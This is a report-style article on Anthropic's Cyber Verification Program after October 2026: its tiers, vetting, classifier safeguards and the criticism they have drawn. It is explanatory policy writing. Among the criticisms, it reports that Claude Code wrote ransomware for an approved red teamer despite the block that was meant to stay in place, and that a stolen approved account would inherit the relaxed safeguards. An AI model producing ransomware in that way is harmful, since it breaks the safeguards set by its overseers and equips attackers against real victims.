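# Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program after October 2026: access tiers and vetting

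## Why Claude blocks security work, and which programs came before October 2026

The Cyber Verification Program (CVP) lets security workers who apply and pass vetting use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, with fewer automatic blocks on cybersecurity tasks. It started in April 2026 with a single level of access. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged it with Project Glasswing, which had let selected organizations use the company's strongest models to secure critical software, and split the combined program into three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

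Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's general-purpose Claude lines, open to any customer, and Opus is the stronger of the two. Mythos models rank above Opus, and Anthropic does not offer them to the general public. Fable is the public counterpart of Mythos. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, they were the same underlying model with different safeguards.

### Dual use

Defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Suppose a tester at a hospital suspects that a flaw in the patient portal lets strangers log in without a password. She writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw, and runs it against the portal with the hospital's permission. If it works, the hospital has proof of the flaw and a good reason to take the portal down immediately. A thief could use the same program without permission to read patient records at any hospital that runs the software and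 hasn't patched it.

Anthropic's announcement, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 6, 2026), explains that Claude blocks security work because the abilities that help a security team find and fix a vulnerability can also help someone exploit it. Security people call such work dual use.

A request typed to an AI model gives very little evidence of whether it comes from a security tester or a thief, since anyone can claim to have permission. To stop the thief, a company can block the work for everyone or, if it also wants to serve the tester, find out who is asking by some means outside the conversation. Anthropic blocks the work by default and uses the CVP to find out who is asking.

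### What a classifier does

Classifiers do most of the blocking. Anthropic describes them as smaller automated AI systems that run during an interaction and detect when a user requests a potentially harmful cyber task or the model starts to perform one. The company also trains its models to decline dangerous requests and reviews past usage for patterns of misuse. It acknowledges that none of these measures is a perfect defense alone.

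On Opus and Sonnet, the classifier blocks flagged requests. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its flagged requests went to the older Opus 4.8, which answered them, and the user got a notice of the switch. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch.

The classifier is separate from the main model, so Anthropic can relax it for some customers but not others without training a second model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were an earlier example of this approach, which the CVP applies to individual customers.

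The classifier also stops some harmless requests, known as false positives. Anthropic said in June that it had made Fable 5's safeguards stricter than ideal. In October it still called the cyber safeguards on its generally available models conservative, and wrote that they "block most cyber work".

The detailed rules suggest that "most" is a little too strong. The October 2026 text of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists work that any user can still do: secure code review, threat modeling (working out how someone might attack a system), patching known issues, finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code, and sorting security alerts by urgency. Interruptions become likely with tasks such as malware analysis (taking malicious software apart) or exploit validation (proving that a flaw is real, as the hospital tester does). A programmer can therefore usually have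 her own code checked without approval, but someone who analyzes malware for a living probably needs it.

### Project Glasswing, April to June 2026

Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest public model in early April 2026, had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity work. That changed with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7 and chose not to release to the public.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave this reason: AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years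 old and lay in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, but it had reported all three cases to the software's maintainers, and fixes were out before it published.

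Anthropic worried that other developers would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview and might release them without protections. Glasswing was an attempt to find and fix flaws in critical software before that happened. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. These organizations were to scan their own systems and open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover the cost.

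On June 2 the company announced a much larger second group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 partners and adds approximately 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, with power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware better represented than before. Every newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. The company chose organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, it said, the first group had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. (The count later grew to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all grades.)

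Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Anthropic declined to name the new members, although the data management company Rubrik identified itself as one. Tolomia also reported that partners originally had to keep their findings inside the program, but revised rules let them share findings with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

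In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), Justin Beals, chief executive of the security startup Strike Graph, called a controlled rollout the right instinct but objected to the secrecy, saying that "opacity is not a security strategy". He also warned that the organizations with access become valuable targets. That warning is hard to dismiss, because an intruder who takes over an approved account gets the approved user's version of the model, however carefully Anthropic vetted that user. The later program's account security requirements address that risk but do less about his complaint that outsiders have no way to check.

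Glasswing also had only about 200 members, while Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic planned to close part of that gap by scaling up the CVP.

### The first Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic had promised the CVP in a footnote to the Glasswing announcement. It wanted to try out its new cyber blocks on a weaker model before it relied on them for Mythos, and it expected the blocks to get in the way of legitimate security professionals. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.7, whose release Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) dates to April 16, nine days after Glasswing began. Anthropic said it had even experimented during training with holding back the model's cyber abilities. It shipped Opus 4.7 with automatic blocks and,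 in the same announcement, invited people who do vulnerability research, penetration testing or red teaming to apply for the new program. (Penetration testing and red teaming are authorized attacks on a system, carried out to find its weaknesses.)

The rules as they stood in July 2026 are in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. The company sorted the activity it blocked into two categories:

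- **Prohibited use** covered activity that is almost always malicious and has little or no defensive value. Anthropic's examples were mass data exfiltration, which means copying data out of a system in bulk, and the writing of ransomware. CVP approval did not lift these blocks.
- **High-risk dual use** covered activity with legitimate defensive applications, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive security tools. The classifiers blocked this by default too, but a defender could apply to have the block adjusted.

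The program had a single level of access, which eased the dual-use blocks for approved applicants. It was free and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic aimed to email a decision within two business days. Approval applied to a specific organization account, so a tester who switched from her employer's account to a personal one would run into the blocks again.

Applicants also had to accept data retention, the storing of prompts and outputs. Customers whose contracts ruled that out could set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. The CVP covered Anthropic's own apps and API and Microsoft's Foundry cloud service, but in July it was not available through Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI, two other cloud services that sell access to Claude. Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by people it had approved.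 It offered a form for appeals.

By the summer of 2026, security teams had two imperfect options. The CVP was quick and open to applications, but it did not include the Mythos models. Glasswing provided Mythos only to a small group that Anthropic selected in consultation with the US government. A capable penetration testing firm whose clients were ordinary businesses had little chance of getting into Glasswing.

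### The August preview and the October merger

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with Mythos-level ability but with cyber work blocked. Anthropic noted on its site that the US government ordered a halt to all access to both new models under its export controls. The company later redeployed Fable 5.

On August 21 Anthropic previewed wider access to Claude Mythos 5. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it reasoned that someone with direct access to the model can try to steer it toward harmful uses, while someone who receives only a fixed kind of output, such as a suggested patch or a security alert, has much less room to do so. Anthropic therefore opened indirect access first. It made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, its product for scanning a customer's own code, and began working with security vendors to build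 the model into their tools.

The CVP was then to give approved teams direct access in stages. They would first be able to do a broader range of dual-use work with Opus and Sonnet "in the coming weeks". They would later get access to Mythos-class models, starting with defensive tasks such as checking whether a reported vulnerability is real.

The new program launched on October 6, with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 included in all three tiers. Reuters, in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), said it combined Glasswing and the original CVP, with separate verification requirements and security controls for each tier. Reuters called Mythos the company's most cyber-capable family, but Anthropic's October help page called Opus 5.5 "our most capable cyber model yet".

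Existing members did not have to reapply. They kept their existing models under their old terms, and Anthropic assigned them to a tier for the new models. Glasswing members went to Specialized Access, the least restricted of the three tiers. Its stated purpose is testing systems such as power grids, but it started with a large group of existing members, many of whom had joined to find flaws in their own software.

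The table follows the help page as it stood on December 2, 2026, also titled Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Purpose | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Defending systems: responding to incidents, analyzing malware, building detection, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person |
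| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks: penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits and offensive tools | Organizations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques | Organizations only | Up to 25 |

Members of every tier can use the same Claude models, which by December included Mythos 5.2. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards, and some activity stays off limits even in Specialized Access.

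OpenAI also restricts its cyber models to verified defenders, through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company planned to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, at a time when about 40 organizations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By November 2026, OpenAI had renamed the program Daybreak Access and was running it in two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which is open to individuals, eases refusals for defensive work on some of OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red is for approved organizations that do authorized offensive testing, and only this tier includes the specialized cyber models. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, launched on November 5 and requires a further approval on top of Red. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*,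 reported that OpenAI was starting with a small number of customers because of concerns about misuse. An individual researcher can therefore get Anthropic's restricted Mythos models through Defense Access, with offensive work still blocked, but cannot apply for OpenAI's cyber models.

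## How Anthropic checks and decides an application

According to Anthropic's help page as of December 2, 2026, applicants to the Cyber Verification Program fill in a form in Anthropic's Verification Portal, prove who they are, describe their security work, accept the terms and wait for an email. People on the free plan can't apply, but applications are open to anyone with a paid Claude plan, a linked account at a cloud service that sells Claude, or an account with billing set up on Claude Console, where developers manage their use of the models.

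### Business or individual

Applicants verify as either a business or an individual, and Anthropic tells them to choose carefully. The business category includes nonprofits, universities and government teams. The individual category is for people who apply for themselves, such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who report flaws to companies for rewards. The two higher tiers are closed to individuals and require organizations to have a Claude Console or Claude Enterprise account. The smaller Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access.

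Anthropic wants one application per organization, and it must come from an Owner or Primary Owner of the organization's Claude account or an Admin of its Console account. The hospital tester who wants to prove a flaw in the patient portal therefore needs one of these people to apply. That person can then give her access.

An "organization" here means an account with Anthropic, so a hospital with both a Claude account and a Console account counts as two organizations and needs two applications. Approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. Nobody can edit or cancel an application after submitting it, so an administrator who applies from the wrong account has to apply again or ask Anthropic's sales staff for help. Anthropic also wants the applicant's email address to be at the organization's own domain, and an account holder can't change the address later.

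Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must also link their cloud account to the portal by running a command that shows they administer the account. Amazon Bedrock, which the original program left out, still accepts only customers with an exemption from data retention. Customers who use another company's app built on Claude need an enrollment link from that company.

### Proof of identity

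Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona Identities, to check identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, as of August 2026, a person needs a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driver's license or national identity card. They also need a phone with a camera, because Persona may ask for a live selfie. Scans, digital driver's licenses, student cards and employee badges aren't accepted. Someone who applies for an organization goes through the same check and also provides the organization's legal name, address and business registration number.

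Persona keeps the images on its own systems. Anthropic can view them there, for instance to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or use identity data to train its models. If the check fails because of a blurry photo or an expired document, the applicant can retry several times and then contact Anthropic through a help form.

A passport doesn't show whether its holder defends systems or attacks them, and a criminal with a valid one would pass this step. The check probably still deters some people, because it ties a real name to the account and makes it harder to return after a ban.

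Passing the identity check also doesn't guarantee approval, at least at OpenAI. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported that OpenAI's program rejected them even though Persona had confirmed their identity. OpenAI's support staff could not find out why, and the user suspected a bug. The user also wrote that Anthropic had "instantly verified" them for the CVP.

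### The description of the work and the evidence

The applicant next describes what the team does and how it will use Claude. Organizations also formally attest that they have certain security controls, and higher tiers require more of them.

In the original program, the applicant's description of its use cases set the limits of the approval. One approval email from September 2, 2026, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which has appeared on the website of the company Fintable, eased the blocks only for "the use cases you described in your submission". Anthropic reserved the right to narrow or revoke the approval if the account's activity went beyond them. Since October, the tier has set most of the limits, but in Red Team Access and Specialized Access an organization can still add only people from the team it named in its application.

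For Defense Access, Anthropic's December page lists no proof of past work among the requirements. Red Team Access does require proof, such as a testing accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic's advice is to send evidence that its reviewers can check independently:

- A link to a public registry, a certification directory or the page of whoever issued a certificate is best.
- If no public link exists, the applicant should upload the full, dated document.
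- A screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. (Anthropic gives no reason, but anyone can edit a screenshot, and people write their own profiles.)
- The applicant's own website works for some items, such as a description of its testing services.

The name on the evidence must match that of the person or organization applying. Every link must work and be public, so a bug bounty hunter with a hidden profile would have to make it visible first.

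These rules favor people who work in public. AppSec Santa, a one-person publication on application security, described its own application to the original program in May 2026. Its author had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help analyze a worm that had hijacked a release of the password manager Bitwarden's command-line tool, and Claude had refused. The author applied at noon, citing a published article on the worm and write-ups by three security companies, and received approval at 3:27 that afternoon. Claude then gave a full technical answer to essentially the same request.

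From this and a few other early approvals, AppSec Santa concluded that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organization. This was a guess from a small sample with no rejections, but it fits the advice Anthropic later published. An analyst whose employer forbids her to publish would have less to show, which matters most if her team wants Red Team Access.

### Five factors that can lead to refusal

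On October 24, 2026, Anthropic's help page listed five factors that help explain why an organization might not get access. The list was gone on December 2. Anthropic may well still apply all five, but the newer page doesn't mention most of them.

**The nature of the work.** Anthropic built the program for defense, and organizations whose main business falls outside that may not be eligible. This is presumably meant to keep the less restricted models away from companies that would use them against other people's systems, such as a broker that sells exploits. Anthropic didn't say which businesses it had in mind. It can't exclude everyone who attacks systems, because penetration testers do that for a living and have their own tier.

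**Verification.** Anthropic has to be able to confirm who an organization is and what it does, to guard against impostors and shell companies. This requires less judgment than most items on the list, since there is a definite answer to whether a registration number belongs to the company. It is harder to establish what the company does, and the public evidence helps with that.

Anthropic considers the legal and regulatory environment an organization operates in, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities to another use, and the risk that someone compels access. An applicant can therefore be refused through no fault of its own. For example, Anthropic could trust a security firm's staff completely and still refuse the firm because its government can order it to hand over its accounts. The October page named no countries and set no threshold, so this part of the decision depends heavily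 on Anthropic's judgment.

Anthropic said it was more cautious about organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it saw a higher risk that their work would lead to capabilities being passed on or repurposed. For example, an exploit that a contractor writes to test one network could help an intelligence agency spy on a different network. Anthropic did not ban these organizations, and because it specified "primarily", a firm with a few police contracts may not face the same caution. Anthropic decides how much military or police work is too much. Government bodies can also qualify, and by December Anthropic had published specific requirements for government red teams that want Red Team Access.

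Higher access tiers have stricter requirements, and the highest, Specialized Access, involves a review conducted with the US government. Applicants can read many of the requirements in advance, so the tier's effect on a decision is fairly predictable. But Anthropic warns that fitting one of its published descriptions for Red Team Access doesn't guarantee approval.

Anthropic gave the factors no weights and didn't present the list as complete. A company with mostly commercial clients and one large defense contract could read all five and still not know how Anthropic would decide its application.

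### How long a decision takes

Anthropic has changed its target twice since the original program's two business days:

| Application | Target on October 24, 2026 | Target on December 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Seven business days | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Seven business days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Seven business days | No set target |

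The single October target was probably never a good guide to waiting times for the higher tiers. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026), published on October 9, cited Anthropic's launch announcement and reported a wait of a few days for Defense Access and some weeks for Red Team Access. The December version of the help page is therefore closer to what Anthropic said at launch. The published target became much shorter for defensive teams, but penetration testing firms now have to plan for a wait of more than two weeks.

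Anthropic may respond within the target time by asking for more information instead of giving a decision. If a review runs late, Anthropic tells applicants not to reapply or contact support. They can follow the status in the portal.

In October, applicants filled in a single application, and Anthropic placed them at the highest tier that their information supported. By December, applicants chose which tier to request. Anyone who asks for Red Team Access or Specialized Access and qualifies for a lower tier gets the lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest of the request. A red team can therefore start on malware analysis under Defense Access while it waits for permission to write exploits. This makes the delays less of a problem, though a firm that sells only penetration tests gains little from it.

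Approval takes effect automatically on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. On Enterprise plans and in Console, an administrator first has to assign the program to the right roles or workspaces. Anthropic suggests checking that assignment first if an approved user still runs into blocks. Customers who use a cloud service wait about five more business days for the Mythos models.

### Refusal, reapplication and withdrawal

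A refused applicant keeps access to the generally available models and any lower tier that Anthropic approved. As of December 2, they can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying mainly when something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. It also suggests checking whether they applied from the wrong account or chose the wrong type of verification.

Reapplying after the short one-week wait is more useful to someone who forgot a certificate than to someone who sent everything and disagrees with the decision. Anthropic doesn't promise that a different person will review the second application or that a refusal will include specific reasons. An applicant refused because of the country it operates in may have nothing new to send.

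Such applicants could use the original program's appeal form, which was still on Anthropic's help page in July. The October 24 and December 2 versions of the page don't mention it. Anthropic has a help form for failed identity checks and an appeal form for banned accounts. The September approval email also mentioned a form for false positives, but only for users already in the program. None of these is a published way to appeal a refusal.

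Anthropic can also review, narrow or withdraw access after granting it. The October page gave no conditions for this. The December version allows it at any time, in Anthropic's "sole discretion", if the company sees activity that violates its policies. The added condition gives members a little more protection on paper, because it ties withdrawal to their conduct. But Anthropic decides whether a violation took place, and the help page offers no notice period or hearing. A team that relies on Claude during an attack on its network would be safer with another tool ready.

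### A private company's judgment

Under this process, Anthropic decides who counts as a defender, and it has commercial interests in the outcome. It has a reason to approve applicants because approved customers pay to use its models. But some applicants sell tools that may compete with Claude Security, Anthropic's own code-scanning product, which could give it a reason to refuse them. There is no evidence here that either interest has swayed a decision, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic's help pages give no figures for applications, approvals or refusals.

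In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), a red teamer, compares the program with the checks that banks run on their customers. Banks must verify who holds an account, learn what normal activity looks like and examine risky customers more closely, and US law can hold them liable if they don't. Helton couldn't tell whether Anthropic had adopted similar checks for legal protection or for safety. Legislators set the duties that banks must meet, but Anthropic wrote the program's criteria itself and can remove them from a help page.

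Helton also complained that the vetting was too weak. Anthropic approved Helton's application after a few days in the spring of 2026, and Helton wrote that the process "wasn't exactly robust". Claude Code then wrote ransomware on request, although the program was supposed to keep blocking that. AppSec Santa praised the program for approving its application in three and a half hours, but a review that short can't be very thorough. Both accounts concern the original program, and the longer reviews for Red Team Access may be more thorough. Defense Access is still open to this criticism because of its two-day target.

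Anthropic checks whether it should ease the blocks on a customer's account, which is far from an audit of the customer's products. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, the security company Secure.com overstates what approval means by calling its acceptance "an independent read on how we operate, not a marketing badge". But if buyers start to treat approval as a credential, a security firm that is refused will lose standing with them as well as access to a model.

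Anthropic can reasonably defend deciding applications itself, since it runs the models and has to choose whose requests to answer, but it could still let someone else set the criteria or hear appeals. When it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that an independent body with public- and private-sector members might be the ideal home for large-scale cybersecurity projects in the medium term. It was referring to securing software and didn't mention vetting. Such a body could plausibly do both, but as of December 2 the help page directed every applicant to Anthropic's portal and mentioned no outside body that could overturn a refusal.

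## Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis and the protection of critical systems

Defense Access is the broadest tier of the Cyber Verification Program and the only one open to individuals. It eases the blocks on defensive security work but keeps most of those on offensive work.

### The work it opens

Suppose a computer at a regional hospital starts contacting an unfamiliar server at three in the morning. The hospital's response could involve every kind of work that Anthropic's help page listed under this tier on December 2, 2026:

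- Security operations is the routine watch over a network. An analyst sees the alert and decides whether to wake someone.
- Incident response starts once the team believes an intruder is inside. Staff work out which machines the intruder reached, cut them off and restore them.
- Malware analysis means taking apart the suspicious program on the computer to learn what it does, such as whether it steals passwords.
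- Detection engineering is the writing of rules that will catch the same program on other machines.
- Vulnerability triage and validation means sorting flaws by urgency and confirming that they are real. The hospital would want to know which flaw let the intruder in and where else it has the same one.

Malware analysis shows why defensive work sets off the classifiers. An analyst may ask how a malicious program hides from antivirus software, and someone who wants to write better malware would ask the same question.

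The hospital could do part of this without applying, since code review, patching and the triage of security alerts were still open to every user on December 2. Anthropic's October list had also included threat modeling and finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code. Both were missing by December 2, but Anthropic gave no sign that it had started blocking them, so it probably just shortened the list. A team whose work is never blocked has little reason to apply.

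Triage may be the most useful item for a team with little time. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* cites an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached its public disclosure ledger and only 202 were listed as fixed. Garrity also found in September that attackers had exploited just two of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or Glasswing members. Some fixes may not have reached the ledger yet, but a hospital with one person to install patches needs to know which flaws to fix first more than it needs a longer list.

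The tier's limit is least clear for validation. Confirming a flaw often means writing a small program that triggers it, which is already a simple exploit, and Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access. The help page doesn't define the boundary between the two. A program that crashes a test copy of the software is probably validation, while one that reliably takes control of other people's machines probably isn't. In Anthropic's test, the tier's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts at multi-stage attacks, but that result doesn't show how they would treat the cases in between. The hospital tester who wants to prove that strangers can log in to the patient portal might get help under this tier or might have to ask for the higher one.

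### Who qualifies

On December 2 the help page listed security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and independent researchers, as well as staff in other roles whose regular duties involve security. Anthropic also suggests Defense Access for developers whose work touches on security.

Infrastructure operators of any size can apply. Todd gives regional hospitals and municipal utilities as examples, and also mentions smaller security firms. This is a big change from Project Glasswing, whose members Anthropic chose itself. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier took Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview as a sign that the company was serious, but objected that a private company was making "unilateral decisions" about which critical infrastructure got defended first. Open applications meet part of his objection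 because a small hospital no longer has to wait for an invitation, though Anthropic still decides whether to admit it.

Published accounts differ on the requirements for researchers who work alone. At launch, Reuters (in Claims Journal) and Todd both reported that these researchers needed a record of reported vulnerabilities. They used almost the same words, so both probably took the condition from Anthropic's announcement. The help page's instructions for applicants did not include this condition on October 24 or December 2.

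The help page is the better guide here because it is newer and lists what applicants have to provide. A researcher without a record can apply, but a record probably helps, since Anthropic mentions public bug bounty profiles in its advice on evidence that speeds up a review. Reviewers may also apply the October condition without listing it, and nothing Anthropic has published rules that out.

### Plans and the number of users

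Defense Access is available on the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, through the API, and through the major cloud services, with the restrictions on Amazon Bedrock described earlier. Unlike the higher tiers, it has no default limit on the number of approved users in an organization. Because this is only a default, Anthropic could still set a limit for a particular customer.

An organization's plan determines how precisely it can assign access. Enterprise administrators assign it by role, and Console administrators assign it by workspace, a separate area within the account. On a Team plan, access always covers every user. This conflicts with Anthropic's advice to treat access like any other special privilege and to leave out employees who do no security work. If a ten-person company on a Team plan has access, its bookkeeper gets the same reduced blocks as its security engineer, and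 so does an intruder who steals the bookkeeper's password.

Anthropic also tells small security firms on a Team plan not to serve customers from that account until it has approved the service, even if the staff who serve customers never use the security features.

### Illustration: a town water utility

The utility in this example is hypothetical, but real utilities face the same kind of threat. Teale (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* that more than 100 water systems have contacted the Water Watch Center since it launched in August, after cyberattacks linked to Iran and other technical problems.

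Suppose the utility has one technician and nine office staff, who share a Team plan. The technician finds an unknown program on the computer that operators use to control the pumps. If the utility has Defense Access, she can ask Claude to reverse-engineer the program, list the servers it contacts and work out whether it can send commands to the pumps. She can then ask for detection rules to find it on the other computers. When the pump manufacturer announces a flaw, Claude can help her check whether the utility's equipment has it and how soon she needs to act.

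To get this, the utility applies as a business and attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (passwords for software) at least every seven days. Stricter rules on both start on December 15. The technician would be better off opening a separate Console account first and applying from there. She could then be the only member of an approved workspace, and the ordinary blocks would still apply to the nine office staff.

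She can't use Defense Access to have Claude attack the control system and see how far an intruder would get, because that is penetration testing and requires Red Team Access. A utility with one technician has no red team to name in an application. If the utility hires outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply. The utility can't get Specialized Access instead, because Anthropic states that operating critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify and that Defense Access suits most operators.

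The technician still has to do the repairs. Claude can help her decide which controller to replace first, but she also needs money for a new one and a time when the water can be shut off to install it. Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission on October 8 to help defenders of infrastructure and open-source software, and acknowledged that they face severe resource shortages. The mission includes on-site engineers, which a utility like this one might need more than a better model.

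### Illustration: an independent bug bounty hunter

The second hypothetical applicant works alone on a Pro plan. She looks for flaws in the websites of companies that invite outsiders to test their sites and pay for what they find.

She applies as an individual, with her passport and a phone. Her bounty work is on other companies' systems, but Anthropic counts it as internal use as long as she works independently and follows each bounty program's rules, so she doesn't need the separate approval required for client work. She can use the Mythos models, though on a Pro plan she has to buy usage credits for them. On Max or Ultra, she could spend up to half of her weekly usage limit on Mythos and Fable models before she needed credits.

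Suppose a bug bounty researcher suspects that an online shop lets one customer see another's orders. Claude can help her confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is and write the report. If she then wants to combine it with a second flaw to take over a customer's account, her work is closer to exploit development, and Claude may decline to help. She can earn less as a result, because bounty programs often pay more when the finder can show that a flaw allows serious damage.

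Her approval covers only her, so a friend who helps with the research has to apply separately. If the shop later hires her to test its new website, she can't use her Defense Access for the job. She also has to accept data retention, so Anthropic will hold details of flaws that the shop hasn't fixed yet.

The original program may have suited an independent bug bounty hunter better in one respect. In its September 2 approval email to the company Fintable, Anthropic eased the blocks on "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases". AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person publication, got its approval in an afternoon, which shows that people working alone could join. A hunter who joined before October keeps those terms on the older Opus and Sonnet models. One who joins now gets stronger models, but Anthropic has moved penetration testing and red teaming to a tier she can't enter.

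### The limit on individuals

Many vulnerability researchers work alone, and some are very good. Under the current rules, they cannot get more than Defense Access as individuals, however many flaws they have reported, while a new employee on an approved company's red team can get Red Team Access without having reported any.

Researchers were already complaining about the blocks before the tiers existed. In July, Antipov reported in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) that commercial models could refuse to analyze how someone might exploit a flaw even when the product's owner had authorized the research. According to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), some security researchers were leaving restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. Defense Access should win back some of these researchers because it covers validation and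 includes the Mythos models, but it does much less for those who mainly write exploits.

The limit also affects competition. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) noted that an advantage in security now comes partly from access to models, and raised the question of whether people with special access would find flaws that others couldn't. Bug bounty hunters are especially exposed, since a company usually pays only the first person to report a flaw. A hunter with Defense Access may be competing with a firm whose version of Claude will write the exploit.

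Anthropic's help pages don't include a reason for the limit. On October 24, Anthropic wrote that only Defense Access was open to individuals "at this time", which suggested that the rule might change. The December 2 version has the same rule without those words.

Still, the company may have good reason to want one. In June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of Mythos-class cyber abilities. If filters can't reliably distinguish legitimate testers from criminals, a lot depends on who gets access and who monitors them. The ransomware that Claude Code wrote for Helton supports the same conclusion.

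Verification is the weaker argument for the limit. Anthropic checks an individual's passport, and a public record of reported flaws is at least as easy to check as a company's description of its testing services. A company may also have dozens of approved users, and Anthropic takes the company's word that it has checked their backgrounds.

Supervision is a better reason. Red Team Access requires company accounts, devices that the organization controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. With these rules, at least one other person is able to notice misuse. Someone working alone can buy a separate laptop but has no independent supervisor, so Anthropic's monitoring may be the only way to catch misuse.

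Anthropic doesn't apply this reasoning consistently, however. Its December page allows a security firm to support a Red Team application with a recent credit, in the firm's own name, for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. This route has no stated minimum number of staff, so a researcher who sets up a one-person company and reports a flaw under its name might qualify if the company also meets the security requirements. Without such a credit or another accepted proof, she must use the route for smaller firms, which requires at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. In practice, Anthropic may well turn down one-person companies anyway.

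OpenAI was at first less restrictive with individuals. From June 1, 2026, it required individual members using its "most cyber capable and permissive models" to turn on stronger account security, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. This protected accounts from theft but did not require anyone to supervise their owners. By November, OpenAI had also limited its specialized cyber models and authorized offensive testing to organizations. An independent researcher who wants an AI model's help with exploits now has to join an organization, try to qualify as a company, or use an unmonitored open model.

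## Red Team Access: organizations that test systems by attacking them

Red Team Access covers everything in Defense Access and adds authorized attacks. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic listed under this tier penetration testing, red teaming, adversary emulation, and the development of exploits and offensive tools.

### The work it adds

The regional hospital could hire testers to attack it in several ways. For a penetration test, it names a system, such as the patient portal, and the testers look for as many ways in as they can. A red team exercise starts with a goal, such as copying patient records, and the testers choose their own route. The staff who watch the network usually don't know about the exercise, so the hospital also learns whether they notice the attack. In adversary emulation, the testers copy the known methods of one attacker, such as a ransomware gang that has attacked other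 hospitals.

All of this takes exploits and tools. The tester who suspects a flaw in the portal could have Claude write a working exploit and combine it with a second flaw to see how far an intruder would get. She could also have it build tools to reuse on later tests, such as a program that keeps hidden control of a computer after a break-in.

At launch, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* that members may test only systems they are authorized to assess. Some actions, such as deploying ransomware, stay blocked even with permission.

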